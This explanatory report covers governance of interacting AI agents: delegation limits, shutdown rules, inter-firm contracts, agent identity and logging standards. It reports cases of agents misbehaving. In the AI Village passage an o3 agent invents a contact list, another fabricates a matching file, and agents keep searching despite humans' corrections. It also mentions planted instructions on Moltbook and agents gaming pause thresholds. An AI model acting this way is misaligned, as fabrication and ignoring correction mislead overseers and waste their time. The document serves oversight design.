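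Limits on delegation keep agents from using each other's permissions to get around their own restrictions. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments can send a request to one that is, and the paying agent may treat the request as already approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Developers can prevent it by giving each helper less authority than the agent that delegated the task, and by checking permission again at every sensitive action. For example, a travel orchestrator with a budget of $5,000 could give a booking agent $800 for one flight. The payment agent would then refuse a $900 fare, even though it is within the orchestrator's budget.

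A rule for stopping an orchestrator has to cover the agents it started, which may otherwise keep running unsupervised. The shutdown signal should pass down the chain to every agent, and each agent should have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. The people on duty also need the power to stop an agent and undo its work. A company can test these people by adding known errors to the requests they review. If they catch 18 of 20 errors at 50 requests an hour but only 9 of 20 at 200, the company should slow the agents down or hire more reviewers.

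The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a workspace, shows why one authority over everything isn't enough. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others took the file as proof that the list had existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues suggest that a label on each shared file, recording who created it and on what evidence, would have made the mistake easier to see. The operator eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but only after the agents had wasted those four days.

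If a company's own agents harm an outsider, the company has no other deployer to blame. It may be able to recover any compensation it pays if its contract with a vendor that supplied one of the agents allows it.

### Several organisations share rules

When agents belong to different companies, the companies need an agreement and shared infrastructure, such as message formats and a common way to identify agents. They can write the rules together, or a marketplace can set them for everyone who joins. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same international framework.

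A member can't test the whole combination of agents alone, because it can't inspect or run the other members' agents. The agreement can require joint tests in a copy of the real environment. Without joint tests, a member can only build stand-ins for the other agents, and its results depend on how well it guesses their design.

A platform between the members can pause all trading when prices or the use of a shared resource cross a limit. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact limit secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below it. Each member also signs the part of the record that covers its own agents, which makes it hard for the member to give a different account later.

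Hu and colleagues want each party to write a "responsibility envelope" before deployment, a document stating what the party owes to those who rely on its system and when it has to step in. They also want people to practise the incident response plan. Finally, they call for testing every combination of components that might run together, which is realistic for two trading partners but not for a large marketplace.

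### An agreement between two trading firms

Suppose the buyer and the supplier in the hospital case want to keep trading through their agents after the late delivery. They could agree on the following terms:

| Term | What the firms agree | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Each agent has an owner whom the other firm can phone at any time | Whether a warning reached the right company |
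| Definitions | "Deadline" means arrival at the hospital | Whether a delivery was late |
| Spending limit | The buyer's agent may spend $20,000 per order, and a new limit applies once the supplier confirms receiving it | Whether an order above the new limit binds the buyer |
| Delegation | The supplier's agent may hire only three listed carriers | Whether the supplier may use a carrier the buyer never approved |
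| Handoff duties | The sender states the place and time of arrival, and the receiver repeats them before accepting | Which firm broke its duty |
| Shared log | Both firms keep signed records for two years, and a missing record counts against the firm that should have kept it | What the agents told each other |
| Stop rule | Either firm may pause trading, and either may cancel an order within an hour | Who bears the cost of orders placed after a warning |
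| Indemnity | A firm whose agent breaks a duty covers the other's resulting losses, and the firms split the loss if both or neither did | Who finally bears the hospital's claim |
| Insurance | Each firm carries $1 million of cover that includes losses caused by its agents | Whether a firm must be insured for such a loss |

The handoff duties would probably have prevented the original delay. On Monday, the sales agent would have had to repeat the place and time of arrival. It had only a warehouse departure time, so it would have had to ask for the arrival time or state a wrong one, which the purchasing agent could have corrected.

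The spending limit term in the table covers a problem that Reid and colleagues describe. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises days into the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller can say that it relied on the agent's authority, and the buyer that it had withdrawn that authority. Under the term, the deal stands unless the seller had confirmed the lower limit. The buyer could still cancel within the hour, and should make its agent check the limit again just before committing.

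An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Suppose another late delivery costs the hospital $80,000 and the buyer covers the loss. If only the supplier's agent broke a duty, the supplier owes the buyer $80,000. If both agents broke duties that contributed to the delay, or neither did, each firm bears $40,000. The equal split is somewhat arbitrary, but it covers cases where nobody was at fault and avoids a long argument about degrees of responsibility.

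The supplier is more likely to be able to pay if it has insurance that covers the loss. If its policy makes it pay the first $10,000 of any claim, the insurer pays the other $70,000 of the $80,000. But if the policy excludes losses caused by AI agents, the supplier must pay the full amount itself, and the buyer would recover little if the supplier went bankrupt. The buyer should therefore read the policy before the agents start trading.

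The firms will still disagree about some facts, so Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on an arbitrator and a standard of evidence. None of this binds the hospital or its patients. If they sue, the indemnity only determines how the two firms share the bill.

### Tying an agent to a developer and a deployer

These terms are useful only if each firm can tell whose agent it is dealing with. Agent identity links a running agent to the parties behind it, usually through a chain of signed statements. The developer signs each version of its software. The deployer signs a credential stating that a particular agent runs that version and acts on the deployer's behalf. The agent signs its messages with its own key, and the other side checks the chain back to companies it knows. If the deployer runs ten copies of an agent, each needs its own identity so that a harmful order can be traced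 to the copy that sent it.

When an agent delegates a task to a helper, it can pass on a narrower credential than its own, such as one that allows a single booking. This lets the other party see who the helper works for and what it may do.

Withdrawing a credential is harder than issuing one. Reid and colleagues explain that, without a central provider in touch with everyone who might check a credential, no one can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly. If each lasts an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for at most that long, but an agent that negotiates for a week needs 168 in a row.

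Even a perfect identity doesn't show a trading partner whether the agent understood the order, what private instructions it has, or whether its owner is insured. The purchasing agent in the server example had a valid identity throughout. Tracing an identity can also lead to a company with no assets, or to a developer who did nothing wrong.

### Standards for identity and logging in December 2026

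Companies that want to build such a system today can choose from many standards, but none of the main ones is binding by itself. In February, the US federal standards agency NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which promises "voluntary guidelines", support for shared protocols, and research into agent identity. NIST (2026) also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting agents.

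Work on identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The draft was open for comment until 2 April. In August, NIST used the comments to warn companies against repeating security mistakes that have troubled identity systems for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in the same series on 27 October.

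Other groups are working on the same problem. In March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in online, told NIST that the systems that agents rely on for identity and access were "still maturing". By December there were so many proposals that Flanagan (2026) wrote a guide to them, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Two separate teams had chosen the same name, AAuth, for rather different designs.

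Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is guidance rather than law, and according to Srinivasan it was the first from a government specifically for agentic AI. Reid and colleagues draw on it when they advise companies to give agents their own identities instead of letting them use an employee's login.

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol, which defines how agents from different providers communicate. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool use and decision points. Both help companies combine their records, but neither requires companies to keep them. A common message format also wouldn't have prevented the mix-up over the surgical kits.

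A contract can make any of these standards binding on the firms that sign it, and private certification can have a similar effect. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies that adopt it to log the full chain of an agent's actions. Srinivasan wants legislators to go further and require a record of every handoff, including which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also wants a standard identity for each agent, because a log is of little use if nobody can connect its entries to a company.

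### Secrets, small firms and duties that miss a risk

Shared records can expose secrets. The buyer's log may contain the highest price it would pay, and the supplier's may list its other customers. Agents also give away information that their owners told them to protect, for example by revealing the reason for a decision when they explain it. If competitors could all read the same log, they might find it easier to keep prices high.

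Firms can avoid most of this by sharing only the fingerprints of their records. Each firm keeps the content and shows it to a neutral expert if something goes wrong. An agent can also prove some facts without revealing the details. For example, it can prove that its owner has enough money for an order without revealing how much the owner has. These methods slow investigations down, and a fingerprint is little help if a firm has lost the content, so the two firms' agreement needs a rule about missing records.

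Another objection is that record-keeping favours large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust slows the spread of agents more than the cost of records does. They cite research on driverless cars, which spread faster in cities that put safety and transparency first. This may be true for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a two-person firm that has to pay for lawyers, joint tests and insurance before its agent can make a sale.

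Much of the cost can be shared. A marketplace could offer standard terms and a test environment to all its members. As a model for agent identity, Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nearly universal service that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. No such service exists for agents, and nobody has the funding or the authority to build one. The market may not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues argue that testing combinations of systems benefits everyone while the tester bears the cost, so in an open market each company does best by not testing.

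Open-source developers often don't know who runs their software, so they can't negotiate an agreement with each deployer or log what every copy does. It makes more sense to give those duties to the deployer and to expect developers to sign their releases and document known risks.

Written duties can also encourage firms to do only what the agreement requires. Suppose the buyer's agent orders 400 surgical kits instead of the usual 40. The supplier's agent repeats the place and time of arrival, as it must, and ships all 400. It has met every duty, although an experienced clerk would have asked about the quantity.

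The firms could add a duty to check unusual quantities, but the next mistake may involve something else. They could also add a general duty to report any sign of an error that a reasonable trading partner would notice. Hu and colleagues judge each party by a similar standard, so that no party gains by staying ignorant. A program can't easily check whether a firm met such a duty, so a person has to decide. The firms would lose some of the speed and certainty of a fixed list, but the agreement would cover risks they hadn't thought of.

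### Agents that meet with no common authority

On the open internet, a company may not know whether the other party is an agent or who runs it. The company can test its own agent against stand-ins for hostile agents, but real agents may behave differently, and online content can change after it has been checked. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. For a time, anyone could edit existing posts there, so a post could become dangerous after someone had found it safe.

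A company can respond by restricting its agent. The supplier could let a public sales agent answer questions and take prepaid orders, but not give credit or hire carriers. This limits the damage a dishonest customer can do, but makes the agent less useful.

The company could instead let its agent deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. Payment networks already offer something similar. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to let an agent shop for them through Mastercard's Agent Pay. The shop and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent made the purchase, and the card issuer knows whose card it was. But people who run agents on their own computers may have nobody to issue them a recognised identity, and nobody can make them get one.

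Reputation scores are a poor substitute, because one person can create many agents that praise each other. Security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or almost 90 agents per person. An agent with a bad reputation can also return under a new name. Limiting each person to one basic credential would make both tricks harder, but the required identity checks are difficult to do at scale.

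NIST's proposed identity project doesn't cover this setting. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may include them. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, because each controls only its own. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other people's business to contain the damage.

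Suppose an anonymous agent poses as a hospital and persuades the supplier's agent to send 400 kits on credit to an empty building. The supplier can prove what its own agent received and did, but it has no enforceable contract, no way to demand the other side's records and nobody to sue. It bears the loss unless its insurance covers this kind of fraud. If a real hospital then runs out of kits and postpones operations, its patients can't claim from the anonymous agent's owner either. They could only claim against a company they can identify, such as the supplier, which may have taken every reasonable precaution.
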